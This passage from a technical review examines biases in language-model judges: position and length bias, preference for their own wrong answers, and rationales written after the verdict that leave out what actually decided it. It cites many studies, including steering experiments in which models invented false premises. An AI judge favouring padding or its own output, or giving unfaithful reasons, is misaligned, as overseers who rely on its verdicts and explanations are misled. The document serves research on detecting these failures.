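The direct judge changes its winner more than twice as often as the reasoning judge, but its squared error is a tenth as large. Jayarao and colleagues would rate the reasoning judge as less biased because they counted winners, while Wang, Zhang and Choi would rate it as more biased because they used squared error. Both measures can be right about the same judge. The reasoning judge's errors are harder to spot from its rationales, because its two opposing rationales both end in near-certainty.

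Reasoning also had mixed effects when GPT-4o ranked seven answers at once. Position influenced the final ranking less when the judge first listed its preference for every pair (a correlation of 0.092) than when it ranked the answers directly (0.118). But the direct rankings agreed with the reference preferences more often (86.1% versus 82.2%). Those references were GPT-4o's own verdicts on pairs, given without reasoning, which may have favoured the direct method. On MT-Bench, where people supplied the preferences, direct ranking was still more accurate (86.8% versus 83.7%).

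### Averaging the orders leaves the rationales behind

The usual remedy is to judge each pair in both orders and combine the verdicts. Awuni and colleagues counted a pair as a tie when the winner changed, so a judge that only followed position would give neither answer an advantage. This makes the label fairer, but the stored rationales no longer match it, because each supports a different winner and the recorded result is a tie. In their panel, this mismatch would affect more than half of the pairs.

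Wang, Zhang and Choi recovered some of the lost information by averaging the probabilities from the two orders before choosing a winner, so that a strong preference in one order could outweigh a weak preference in the other. For Llama 3.1 8B with reasoning, this raised accuracy on RewardBench to 73.1%, from 56.7% when choosing a winner in each order and then averaging. When the two orders lead to opposite conclusions, the final verdict depends on which conclusion the judge held with more confidence. Neither rationale could contain that comparison, because the judge wrote each one without seeing the other.

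## Length bias and self-preference in judges that reason before deciding

Swapping the order of two answers leaves both texts unchanged, so nothing in them can justify a different verdict. The effects of length and authorship are harder to test because both often correlate with quality. A longer answer often covers more, and a strong model's own answer is often better. So a judge that favours long answers and calls them "more thorough" will be right much of the time, as will a judge that favours its own answers and calls them "more accurate".

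A statement like this can be true of the answer without being the reason it won, as with "more thorough" in the basil example. A tester has to separate quality from whatever accompanies it to learn which one the judge responds to. For length, this means making an answer longer without adding content. For self-preference, it means using questions with known answers and looking at cases where the judge's own answer was wrong.

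### Padding an answer without adding content

Suppose someone asks why calendars have leap years, and a tester prepares three answers.

- **Short:** Earth takes about 365¼ days to go round the Sun. A calendar with 365 days drifts by about a day every four years. An extra day every fourth year corrects the drift.
- **Padded:** The short answer, then: "In other words, the calendar year is slightly shorter than Earth's orbit. The gap grows to roughly one day over four years, and adding a day closes it."
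- **Extended:** The short answer, then an equally long passage explaining that century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400.

The padded answer makes the same three points as the short one, so a judge that calls it "more comprehensive" is wrong about the text. The same words would be true of the extended answer. The tester writes 100 such sets and compares each short answer with the other two, and also with a reworded version of itself as a baseline. The results might look like this:

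| Short answer compared with | Other answer wins | Winning rationale says "more comprehensive" |
|---|---|---|
| Reworded version | 50 | 5 |
| Padded version | 70 | 60 |
| Extended version | 80 | 70 |

In this invented example, padding an answer adds 20 wins, and replacing the padding with a real fact adds only 10 more. The claim that the answer covers more is false in 60 of the 70 rationales for padded answers. Because this claim appears almost as often for padding as for new content, it is weak evidence that an answer covers more.

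The test would not show whether length affected the verdict through the judge's reasoning or independently of it, so a stated reason that misdescribes the text could still be the one that drove the verdict.

### Length bias with and without step-by-step reasoning

In 2023, Saito and colleagues described length bias in preference labels from language models. *Judging the Judges* retested it on five newer judges with a similar padding design. For each of 50 questions, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote a short answer and a longer version meant to add elaboration but no new facts. The short answers averaged 64 words and the longer ones 178. The correct verdict was a tie.

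As a control, the judges also compared 25 full answers with versions cut to about 40% of their length, so the longer answer really was more complete. A judge that called a tie on the padded pairs only because it could not recognise completeness would do badly here, but every judge chose the full answer at least 88% of the time.

The baseline prompt asked for a verdict with reasoning, and a second prompt required a step-by-step analysis before the verdict. The score below is the share of padded pairs where the longer answer won minus the share where the shorter one won, so an unbiased judge would score zero.

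| Judge | Baseline prompt | Step-by-step analysis first |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.32 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 | +0.46 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.06 |

Step-by-step analysis did not reduce the preference for longer answers in any judge that had one. Most of the increases in that preference are too small to mean much with 50 pairs. Llama's was one pair and Gemini 2.5 Flash's was four. GPT-4o's increase of 15 pairs is harder to dismiss.

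Claude's shift may partly come from calling fewer ties. In 400 comparisons from MT-Bench, a set of test questions in eight categories, it called 98 ties with the baseline prompt and 14 with the step-by-step prompt. A judge that calls fewer ties has to pick a winner more often, even when the two answers are equivalent. GPT-4o called more ties on MT-Bench when it reasoned step by step, so a drop in ties doesn't explain its result.

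The same prompt also raised Claude's agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench from 58% to 65% and lowered its preference for answers with headings and bullet points over plain prose from 0.68 to 0.49. Length bias may respond differently because a judge that analyzes answers point by point finds more to praise in a longer one. *Judging the Judges* similarly suggests that the more elaborate prompts may lead GPT-4o to see the longer answer as more thorough. In the padding test on small judges described earlier, a prompt that listed criteria also increased the preference for padding.

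In 16 of the 50 padded pairs, however, the intended expansion came out shorter than the original. Elaboration can also make an explanation clearer without adding facts, so some of the preferences for longer answers may have been reasonable.

Other results are more encouraging. Jayarao and colleagues found that Qwen 3 4B kept the same verdict in 83.5% of length tests with reasoning on, compared with 73.9% with it off. Each of their pairs contained one answer known to be better, which reasoning could help the judge find. The padded pairs had no better answer. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) measured length bias on MT-Bench in 21 judges, and all of them scored below 0.011. The paper cautions against generalising, because it used one set of instructions and one way of relating verdicts to length. Judges may also show little length bias on ordinary answers and still favour deliberately padded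 ones, which a model would learn to produce in training if padding raised its reward.

These results cover only verdicts, so they don't show how often a judge that favours a padded answer calls it "detailed" or "comprehensive", as GPT-3.5 did in the molecular biology example. A tester could count such words in rationales for padded and extended answers, as in the leap-year table.

### Choosing one's own wrong answer

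For self-preference, Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions with answers that a program could check. They call self-preference harmful when a judge picks its own answer although it is wrong and the other answer is right:

harmful self-preference rate = pairs in which the judge picks its own wrong answer / pairs in which only the other answer is right

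Eleven judges compared their own answers with those of seven other models. The questions came from MATH500 (500 mathematics problems), MMLU, and MBPP+ (short programming tasks). The judges saw each pair of answers in both orders, and if a judge picked a different answer the second time, the result counted as a tie.

Stronger models chose their own answers more often, and those choices were mostly correct. On MATH500, in pairs with exactly one correct answer, Qwen2.5-72B was right about 97% of the time when it picked its own. But when only the other answer was correct, it still picked its own 86% of the time.

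Both figures can hold because strong models are seldom the only one to be wrong. Suppose a judge compares 1,000 pairs with one correct answer each, and its own answer is correct in 965 of them. It picks its own in 950 of those and in 30 of the 35 where it was wrong:

- own answer correct when picked = 950 / 980 ≈ 97%
- harmful self-preference rate = 30 / 35 ≈ 86%

If this judge wrote "the chosen answer is correct" every time it picked its own answer, the statement would be true in 950 of 980 rationales. Someone who spot-checked a few would probably find nothing wrong.

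Chen, Wei and colleagues then tested whether reasoning reduced the harmful kind. Five judges first gave only a verdict, then wrote a chain of thought before it. For long reasoning, the researchers used five related models that had learned from DeepSeek-R1's outputs. Averaged over the five judges, the harmful self-preference rates were:

| Questions | Verdict only | Chain of thought | Long reasoning |
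|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 50% | 29% | 22% |
| MMLU | 66% | 54% | 49% |
| MBPP+ | 52% | 32% | 11% |

The rate fell at each step for every judge on all three sets. The comparison between no reasoning and a chain of thought is cleaner because it used the same model as judge. The long-reasoning judges were different models that had made different mistakes in their own answers, so reasoning at the time of judging may not explain the whole drop.

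A lower rate doesn't always mean better verdicts, either. Ties don't count as self-preference, so a judge that moved from its own wrong answer to a tie would improve its score without picking the right answer. Some of the rates also vary widely with the opponent. The long-reasoning version of Qwen2.5-32B picked its own wrong answer in 100% of the relevant MATH500 pairs against Mistral-7B and in none against GPT-4o, and its average weights both figures equally.

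### Other models' wrong answers as a baseline

A judge that got a problem wrong may also be unable to recognise the right answer, whoever wrote the wrong one. If so, picking its own answer shows a lack of skill and not favouritism. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, corrected for this by replacing the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question. They kept the correct answer as the opponent and compared the judge's probability of choosing the wrong one each time:

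excess self-preference = P(picks its own wrong answer) − P(picks another model's wrong answer)

Without written reasoning, Qwen2.5-7B gave its own wrong answers on MATH500 an average probability of 49.7%, only 9.4 points more than the roughly 40% it gave other models' wrong answers. Most of what looked like self-preference was a general difficulty in telling right answers from wrong ones.

Roytburg and colleagues attribute an average of 89.6% of measured self-preference to this difficulty, across experiments repeated from four earlier papers. That average makes the remaining bias look more uniformly small than it is, because some of the percentage reductions it includes are above 100%. These occur when a judge prefers other models' wrong answers to its own, and they offset the smaller reductions for judges that remain biased. On MATH500, the average reduction was almost 99%, but Qwen2.5-72B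 still had an excess self-preference of 20 points.

The judge might still prefer its own wrong answer because that answer contains a mistake the judge tends to make. To check this, Roytburg and colleagues used only replacements with the same wrong final answer. Averaged over the three sets of questions, Llama 3.3 70B still favoured its own version by 13 points, Qwen2.5-32B by 12 and Qwen2.5-72B by 8, although most of the smaller judges showed no preference for their own. Both versions gave the same final answer, so a rationale that cited only its correctness could not explain the preference. However, the explanations around the answers could differ in quality, so a judge might have had another legitimate reason.

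Roytburg and colleagues then let five judges write a chain of thought. These are the excess figures, in percentage points:

| Judge | MATH500, verdict only | MATH500, reasoning | MMLU, verdict only | MMLU, reasoning | MBPP+, verdict only | MBPP+, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −4.7 | −7.3 | 0.3 | −12.2 | 1.0 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −3.8 | 4.4 | 23.3 | 9.7 | 9.0 | 4.1 |
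| Qwen2.5-7B | 9.4 | 18.9 | 10.3 | −4.8 | 6.6 | 0.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | −2.8 | 18.4 | 12.9 | 10.3 | 6.9 | 2.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 12.4 | 8.3 | 17.1 | 10.3 | 0.5 | 2.3 |

They conclude that the benefit of reasoning is inconsistent, and report that self-preference seemed to rise in Qwen models and on MMLU. The claim about MMLU holds only before the correction. The uncorrected probability that a judge picked its own wrong answer rose for four of the five judges, but the excess that remained after the correction fell for all five. So on MMLU the judges became more likely to accept wrong answers in general, but favoured their own less.

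The clearest exceptions are Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-14B on MATH500, where the excess rose to nearly 19 points with reasoning. These comparisons are loose, because the results for these judges covered only 29 and 28 examples without reasoning, compared with 148 and 122 with it. The excess was lower with reasoning in 11 of the 15 comparisons, which is better support for reasoning than the paper's summary suggests. But reasoning can't be relied on to remove the bias, since several judges still had an excess of about 10 points or more when they used it.

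### Reasoning models on open-ended questions

Most judging involves questions without a checkable answer, so testers need another reference for quality. In *Beyond the Surface*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) used the majority vote of three other models. To measure self-preference, they took the share of comparisons a model won by its own judgment and subtracted the share it won by the panel's. The panel can also be wrong, and it agreed with human annotators on 74 of 100 comparisons.

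They tested three models built on Qwen2.5-32B, each comparing its own answers with those of Llama 3.1 70B on 500 general requests:

| Judge | Own win rate, by its own verdicts | Own win rate, by the panel | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct (ordinary) | 62.8% | 60.2% | +2.6 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B (reasoning) | 53.8% | 49.0% | +4.8 |
| QwQ-32B (reasoning) | 93.0% | 92.4% | +0.6 |

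One reasoning model overrated itself more than the ordinary model did, and the other less. QwQ had little room to overrate itself, because the panel preferred its answers 92.4% of the time, and its difference of 0.6 points amounts to only three requests. Because the researchers' standard judging prompt asked for just "A" or "B", the result is evidence about models trained to reason, but weak evidence about what happens when a judge writes out its reasons first.

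*Beyond the Surface* also reports that larger models overrate themselves less. This can be consistent with the finding that stronger models favor their own wrong answers more often, because one paper measures bias over all comparisons and the other only over those where the model was wrong. A strong model that makes few mistakes can favor its own answer in nearly all of those cases and still give itself an accurate overall win rate.

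### Whether a judge could know that it favoured its own answer

The results from these three papers don't show how often rationales cite authorship or familiarity. In many of the experiments, the judge wrote no rationale. When a judge does write one, it may be unable to report these influences, because an anonymous answer has no label for it to mention.

In the simplest case, the prompt names the author. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, each choose 20 story elements from a list of 200, then score their own and one another's choices. The models wrote no new text, so judges could not recognise a writing style. Without labels, self-preference disappeared once the researchers accounted for the quality of the choices and the strictness of the judges, and excluded two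 judges that gave nearly everything similar scores.

The researchers then labelled each set as "your own selection" or the work of "another language model", sometimes falsely. The "own" label raised scores by 0.43 points on a seven-point scale compared with the other label, while the true source made almost no difference. They used a high reasoning setting for every model that offered one, so reasoning did not remove the effect. Each judge also wrote two or three sentences to justify its scores. Checking those sentences for mentions of the label would directly test whether the judges acknowledged it, but the published results concern the scores.

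Revealing authorship doesn't always increase self-preference. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that, on a set of medical answers, every judge ranked its own answer more favourably than outside judges did, even without knowing who wrote it. Revealing who wrote each answer slightly reduced the effect, possibly because some judges correct for a bias once the prompt makes it visible.

Familiarity is less visible. Awuni and colleagues measured it by how predictable each answer was to the judge. The average log-probability per token was −0.69 for answers from the judge's own model family and −1.38 for others, or typical token probabilities of about 50% and 25%. Adjusting for this difference reduced the measured preference for the judge's own family by 61%. The researchers don't claim that familiarity caused the preference, because something else could make an answer both predictable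 and appealing.

Familiarity may not fully explain self-preference either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) compared answers that were similarly predictable to the judge. Even among the most predictable quarter of answers, it found a self-preference ratio of 1.48 on programming tasks, where 1 means no self-preference.

An ordinary prompt does not include information about how predictable an answer is to the judge. To cite familiarity accurately, the judge would have to detect this predictability from its own processing and recognise that it affected the verdict. If familiarity did affect the verdict, a rationale that omits it is incomplete, but the omission is not evidence that the judge hid something it could have reported.

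Judges have some ability to recognise their own writing when asked. Mahbub and Feng (2025), in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, separately asked five models which of two answers they had written and which was better. The models were more likely to favour a wrong answer if they had identified it as their own (correlation 0.63). Replacing two words in the judge's answer with synonyms reduced both recognition and harmful self-preference. Human raters considered the edited answers equal in quality to the originals, and the same edits had much less effect when a model judged other models' answers. If replacing two words with synonyms can change a verdict, a rationale that cites only accuracy is incomplete.

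Mahbub and Feng then tried to remove differences in style altogether by having the judge paraphrase the other answer. Recognition and harmful self-preference both increased. They concluded that, without the differences in style, the judge favoured the answer it agreed with. If so, a judge that writes "this answer is correct" could be faithfully reporting a mistaken belief.

Style still affected verdicts when the researchers set it against the judge's own belief about the answer. They paired the other model's correct answer with an explanation written by the judge, and the judge's original wrong answer with one written by the other model. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct answer. Their verdicts improved because the explanation was their own, so even a correct verdict with a true reason can depend on authorship that the rationale leaves out.

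## Whether the verdict is settled before the rationale is written

Padding, answer order and authorship can all change a judge's verdict, but experiments on them rarely show when they take effect. They could settle the verdict before the judge writes anything, or act later by affecting the reasons it writes. When a judge writes its reasoning before its verdict, testers have to find out at what point the verdict is settled.

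### Forcing, cutting and replacing

A forced-verdict test makes the judge choose before it writes any reasons, then compares that choice with its verdict after reasoning. In a truncation test, which Lanham and colleagues used on exam questions, the judge has to give its verdict at successive points in the rationale. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) got answers from DeepSeek-R1 partway through by ending the model's reasoning and adding the start of an answer field, with room for one more token. A replacement test gives the judge a rationale that favours the other answer, as proposed for the basil example.

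Suppose a judge compares 100 pairs, and the verdict it is forced to give before writing a rationale matches its final verdict in 90. The rationale changed the winner in at most 10 pairs, and some of those changes may be noise. But the rationale may still have supported the other 90 verdicts. If the tester replaces it in those 90 pairs with an argument for the other answer, and the verdict changes in 60, then the judge favored one answer from the start in those 60, but a different rationale could still have changed its verdict. Only the remaining 30 verdicts look settled before the rationale was written.

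| Forced verdict | After a rationale for the other answer | Likely reading |
|---|---|---|
| Same as final | Verdict stays | The judge settled early |
| Same as final | Verdict moves | The judge leaned early, but text could overturn it |
| Different from final | Verdict moves | The reasons produced the verdict |
| Different from final | Verdict stays | The forced verdict was probably unreliable |

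The second row complicates the basil example, where a verdict already decided by length was expected to stay the same when the rationale was replaced. A judge may reach a verdict early and still change it when given a text that contradicts it.

### Quick verdicts and reasoned verdicts

Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, had four models judge 100 posts twice, once giving the verdict before the explanation and once after it. The posts came from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. The models chose from five verdicts, including that everyone or no one was at fault. To measure noise, the researchers also ran the verdict-first prompt three times on a larger set of posts and counted how often the three verdicts were not all the same.

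| Model | Verdict changed when the explanation came first | Three repeats not unanimous |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 21% | 3.9% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13% | 6.2% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 27% | 13.4% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 30% | 9.8% |

On average, 22.8% of verdicts changed, against a noise level of 8.3%, so the explanation seems to have affected some verdicts, while more than three-quarters came out the same either way. The noise figure is probably too low for this comparison. The 100 posts were split equally among four kinds of verdict, including the two shared-blame kinds that models changed most easily, whereas more than half of the verdicts in the larger set blamed only the other person.

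*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that many judges became less consistent when told to give a verdict without an explanation. This suggests that the verdict is not always settled before the explanation is written.

Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *SLMJURY*, made the same kind of comparison with small judges that were given a reference solution and marked a model's answer as correct or incorrect. Quick verdicts were limited to 10 tokens and reasoned verdicts to 8,192. Of the 13 judges that could give both kinds of verdict, 8 were more accurate with quick verdicts on mathematics, and 8 were more accurate with reasoned verdicts on general tasks such as common-sense questions.

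If accuracy drops when a judge reasons first, some verdicts must have changed, but the drop gives only loose limits on how many. Phi-4, the best judge overall, was right 89.55% of the time with quick verdicts and 87.17% with reasoned ones. If every change was from right to wrong, only 2.4% of its verdicts changed. If reasoning corrected every error in the quick verdicts (10.45%) and every error in the reasoned verdicts (12.83%) was new, 23.3% changed.

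Averages can hide large effects too. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy was almost the same with quick verdicts (87.56%) as with reasoned ones (87.81%). But on WinoGrande, a set of puzzles about what a pronoun refers to, its accuracy rose from 71.43% to 94.55%, so at least 23% of its verdicts changed. Those changes fit the pattern in which the reasons produce the verdict. Some may have other causes, because the quick prompt told judges to look only at the final answer, and the Qwen3 models also switched to a thinking mode for reasoned verdicts.

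### When the first token is not a verdict

The forced-verdict test assumes that the judge has an early verdict to report. Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) show in *The First Token Is Not the Verdict* that this is often false. They asked five small open models to compare pairs of answers and reply with exactly one character, then obtained the verdict in two ways. The forced reading took whichever of the two verdict letters was more probable as the first token, even if the model was about to write something else. For the other reading, they let the model write up to 500 tokens, or 1,500 if necessary, and looked for its stated conclusion.

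On a set of technical questions, the three Qwen3 judges would have started with something other than a verdict on 12% to 49% of answer pairs, in at least one of the two orders. The rate was below 3% for the other two models. Even the answers' labels affected it: for Qwen3-8B, the rate was 49% with the labels X and Y and 32% with 1 and 2. On an easier set of questions, that model's rate was zero.

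The researchers collected 924 pairs of this kind and swapped the order of the answers. The swap changed the winner in 89.7% of pairs under the forced reading, compared with 47.5% when the judge had written its response. In 827 of the 829 reversals under the forced reading, the winner was whichever answer came first. The forced reading mostly reflected the judge's default preference for the first answer rather than an early opinion about the answers.

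In the worked example, suppose the judge has no early verdict in 20 of the 100 pairs, and its forced letter in those pairs always names the first answer. If its final verdicts there favour each position equally, 10 will match the forced letter by coincidence. The other 80 could all match because the judge had settled early. The tester would still see 90 matches and 10 mismatches, but in 20 pairs the judge would have formed its verdict while writing the rationale, twice as many as the tester would infer from the mismatches.

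On the pairs where the judge did not start with a verdict but formed one while writing, accuracy was near chance with both methods, and the 47.5% reversal rate was close to what coin tosses would produce.

Sometimes a judge started with a verdict letter and then concluded the opposite. Among pairs on which the judge started with a letter, Villuri and colleagues found this reversal in 15 of 271 for Qwen3-4B (5.5%), 14 of 257 for Phi-3.5-mini (5.4%), 8 of 285 for Qwen3-8B (2.8%) and none of 300 for Llama 3.1 8B. In a typical reversal, the judge started with X, discussed the answers, and ended with "Therefore, Response Y better follows the instruction."

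In the reversals, the judge reasoned its way from the opening letter to the other answer, so that letter had not fixed the verdict. A high rate of agreement between the opening letter and the conclusion is harder to interpret. The two matched automatically in any response that stopped after one letter, as the prompt asked, and a judge that went on to explain may have defended the letter because it had already written it. The low reversal rates therefore don't show that written reasons would rarely change a verdict the judge had not yet written down.

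### Removing and replacing the reasons

Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (*Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, 2026) both removed and replaced the reasoning of five small models on four kinds of two-option question. The models had to spot anachronisms, check logical deductions, decide whether behaviour was socially acceptable, and say whether a sentence about sport was plausible. The researchers took 50 responses with correct answers for each model on each task.

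Replacing the reasoning with three dots changed no more than 20% of the answers in 18 of the 20 combinations. Replacing it with mistaken reasoning for the other option changed more answers, including over half of every model's answers on the anachronism questions, even though reasoning barely improved accuracy there. The models could usually reach the same answer without their reasoning but often switched when given reasoning for the other option, which matches the second row of the table above.

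A tester who replaced the reasoning but never removed it would have concluded that it produced the original answers. The results of removing it fit post-hoc justification better, at least for these correct answers. Wrong answers could behave differently, because a model misled by a bad argument might not have given the wrong answer without it.

A judge may also keep its verdict after researchers replace its rationale, and state why. If it writes "that argument overlooks the plastic bag" and returns to its first choice, it has responded to the inserted rationale. For this reason, *RFEval* (2026), which inserted opposing arguments into the output of reasoning models, recorded changes in the later reasoning separately from changes in the answer. Most models often changed both.

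*Judging in Latent Space* (2026) combined truncation and replacement on a judge that reasons in internal vectors instead of words. For 398 pairs, the researchers altered a criterion to favour a chosen answer and saved the resulting reasoning. They then restored the original criterion and supplied longer and longer portions of the saved reasoning. Early portions had little effect, but the full sequence moved the judge's log-odds towards the chosen answer by 2.75 on average, enough to turn an even choice into a preference of about 94%.

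This fits a pattern in which an influence steers the reasoning and the reasoning produces the verdict. The altered criterion was no longer in the prompt, so it could affect the verdict only through the saved reasoning. People can't read this kind of reasoning, and a written rationale might carry less of such an influence.

Replacing one reason can show whether the verdict depends on it. *Cited but Not Consulted* (2026) tested seven open models on legal questions. When the prompt required them to name the governing statute or precedent, they named the correct one in 66.7% to 100% of responses. The researchers then kept the facts of each case and swapped the legal authority for an unrelated one. The verdict changed in 0% to 21.7% of cases on CaseHOLD, a set of questions about US case law, and in 30% to 76.7% of cases on two sets of court decisions. A correct citation was therefore weak evidence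 that the verdict depended on the law cited. Many of the CaseHOLD verdicts apparently rested on something else, such as the facts alone.

### Answers in the activations before the reasoning

Testers can also look for an early answer in the model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes text. Cox and colleagues recorded these at the last token before the reasoning began. For each task, they took 500 training questions, averaged the activations separately for those the model later answered "yes" and those it answered "no", and subtracted one average from the other. The difference gives a direction in the space of activations, and their probe predicted the model's answer to a new question from how closely the activations for that question pointed in this direction.

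They scored the probe by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random "yes" case above a random "no" case. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect prediction gives 1. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

| Task | Probe score before reasoning | Change in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 0.996 | +1.2 points |
| Social behaviour | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Sport | 0.910 | +9.4 points |
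| Logical deduction | 0.748 | +9.7 points |

Cox and colleagues argue that the models often had an answer before reasoning, except on logic problems, where they worked it out as they wrote. The scores mostly support this, but the sport questions are a partial exception. Reasoning helped almost as much on these as on the logic problems, yet the probe predicted the final answers to the sport questions much better.

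Accurately predicting a model's final answer does not prove that the model has already decided. *Conserved Verdicts, Drifting Commitments* (2026) distinguishes the answer a model would give if stopped now from the one it will eventually reach. A probe trained on final answers predicts the eventual answer, and it could succeed before the model has decided if the question makes the reasoning predictable. On the sport questions, the probe for Gemma 2 9B scored 0.956, but replacing the reasoning with dots changed 52% of the model's answers. The dots may have confused the model, though, since it was right 77.8% of the time when the prompt asked for an answer without reasoning.

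To test whether the direction affected answers, the researchers added a multiple of it to the activations at every token after the prompt. For every model and task, this changed more answers than adding a random direction of the same size. In one example, a model first judged a sentence about the footballer Lionel Messi implausible. When the researchers pushed it towards "yes", it wrote that Messi was a basketball player and called the sentence plausible.

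They found two main kinds of faulty reasoning in the changed answers. Sometimes the model invented a false premise, as with Messi, and sometimes it stated true premises but drew a conclusion that did not follow. The second kind suggests that the written reasons did not produce the answer, and a careful reader could notice the faulty inference. An invented premise is harder to classify, because the push may have produced the premise, which may then have produced the answer.

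Cox and colleagues acknowledge that they kept steering the model while it wrote its final answer, so they may have changed the answer letter directly instead of an early decision. The method also rarely changed the answers of the one reasoning model they tried.

*Inducing post-hoc chain-of-thought reasoning in LLMs* reports similar behaviour on multiple-choice questions in three model families. The last few tokens of each option and the separator after it contained a signal for how correct the model considered that option. Strengthening the signal for an option led the model to invent reasoning in that option's favour. Post-hoc reasoning was less common on multi-step mathematics. Neither experiment tested judges, but a comparison between two answers has much the same format as a multiple-choice question, and a judge reads both answers in full before it writes anything.

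### Verdict tokens that copy the reasoning

In *Cherry-pick Override*, Xu (2026) tested whether the probability of a judge's final verdict token is a good measure of how undecided the judge was. The judges were models that checked claims against listed evidence, using an output format that placed the reasoning before the verdict. They could call a claim supported, refuted, conflicting or lacking evidence.

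In 279 responses from GPT-OSS-120B, the chosen verdict had a median probability of 1.000 and never fell below 0.99998. In 57 of them, the model took one side on a claim that the benchmark labels "conflicting", and "conflicting" was never among the 20 most likely tokens. The model had already stated its conclusion in prose, and the verdict token repeated it.

This result is compatible with all three causal patterns. A judge would finish by copying its conclusion whether its reasons produced the verdict, it settled on the verdict early, or length influenced its reasons. The result does show that a tester who wants to know when the judge decided has to look before the verdict token.

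Xu also tested whether written evidence can change the verdict. Four judges listed the evidence for and against each claim, then gave a verdict in a separate call that included their list and the original evidence. GPT-5.6 Terra had wrongly taken a side on 44 conflicting claims, and listing the evidence first corrected 24 of these errors. GPT-OSS-120B corrected 30 of its 72 errors, and Mistral Small 4 corrected 14 of 32. But Mistral Small 4 made slightly more new errors than it corrected, so ordinary variation probably explains some of the changes. When a different provider ran GPT-OSS-120B with the same prompt, 22% of its verdicts changed.

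Judges also ruled against evidence they had just listed. In 18 of the 27 cases where GPT-5.6 Terra still took a side, its list included evidence for the other side. For Claude Sonnet 5, the figure was 23 of 33. Xu calls this an override, but some of these verdicts may be reasonable, because a judge can list a minor objection and decide it doesn't matter. The benchmark's labels are also uncertain. Two people reviewed 20 of the claims, and they never both considered the same claim conflicting.

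### Early verdicts and late verdicts

The timing of a verdict cannot prove that a judge is biased or that its rationale is faithful. A judge can reach a verdict early for a good reason and then cite that reason, while padding in an answer may have steered the reasoning that led to a late verdict.

A tester could run the forced-verdict test with and without a cue to see whether the cue affects the judge before or during its reasoning. Suppose the padded basil answer wins 70% of the time after reasoning and the unpadded version wins 50%. If the forced verdicts show the same 20-point gap, length was affecting the judge before it wrote anything. If both versions win 50% of the forced verdicts, the effect of length arose during the reasoning. The tester would first have to check that the judge actually gives a verdict when asked to start with one, because a forced letter that depends only on the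 answers' positions would also show no effect of length.

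## What probes and interventions show about the causes of a verdict

Most of the experiments so far changed the prompt or the written reasoning and recorded the effect on the verdict. When a model's weights are public, researchers can also examine and change the model's calculations between the prompt and the verdict. In principle, this could show that an answer's length produced the verdict even if the rationale mentions only accuracy.

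### Reading and changing activations

A language model processes text in layers, and its activations at each layer form a list of numbers for every token. Attention heads update these numbers with information from earlier tokens, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) transform the information already present at a token. The final activations at the last token determine the probability of each possible next token, including the verdict.

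A property of the text often corresponds to a direction, which is a fixed pattern of change across the list. Real lists contain thousands of numbers, but suppose a judge had only two, and the first rose whenever answer B was longer. The direction for length would then be (1, 0). If the activations for some pair are (3, 4), researchers can do four things with them:

- **Probing** reads the activations and leaves them alone. After training on many pairs, a probe would learn that a high first number means B is longer.
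- **Steering** adds a multiple of the direction. Adding 2 × (1, 0) gives (5, 4), as if B were longer still.
- **Ablation** removes something. Removing the length direction gives (0, 4). Researchers can also ablate a whole attention head or MLP by setting its output to zero.
- **Patching** copies activations from another run. If the first number was 1 when the two answers had the same length, the researchers replace the 3 with a 1.

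For any direction p, ablation replaces the activations x with x − ((x·p)/(p·p))p. After steering, ablating or patching, researchers run the remaining layers and check whether the verdict changed.

### Decoding, influence and use

Mukherjee and Sitaram (2026), in *Opening LLM Judges*, separate three claims about information inside a judge:

- **Decoding:** a probe can read the information from the activations.
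- **Influence:** changing the activations changes the verdict.
- **Use:** the judge relied on that information to reach the verdict it gave.

In the basil example, a probe might detect from the judge's activations that B repeats itself. That would show only that the information can be decoded, because a model that has read B will represent many facts about it that play no part in the verdict. If steering towards "repetitive" made A win, the researchers would also have shown that this representation can influence the verdict. Even then, the judge could have reached its original verdict without relying on the repetition.

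A rationale's faithfulness depends on whether the judge used the information it cites to reach its verdict. To show this, researchers would need evidence that the information contributed to the verdict in an ordinary run, and that changing it alone would have changed the verdict. Mukherjee and Sitaram say their experiments show that the information can be decoded and can influence the verdict, but leave open whether the judge uses it.

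### Information that the verdict does not reflect

Probes that read a judge's activations can pick the better answer more reliably than the judge does. In *Improving Preference Extraction In LLMs By Identifying Latent Knowledge Through Classifying Probes*, Maiya, Liu and colleagues (2025) gave models two copies of a comparison prompt, one ending in "Choice 1" and the other in "Choice 2". They subtracted one copy's activations from the other's to cancel most of what the two had in common, and hoped that the remainder would show which ending matched the model's own assessment. They trained some probes on human labels. Other probes used no labels and took the direction along which the differences varied most.

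On MT-Bench, both kinds of probe scored about 0.8 on F1, an accuracy measure with a maximum of 1, and beat the models' prompted verdicts. On six other datasets, the probes trained without labels beat prompting for every model except the smallest. The directions also carried over between tasks. For Llama 3.1 70B, a direction found by comparing news summaries scored 0.99 at choosing the more sensible ending to a story.

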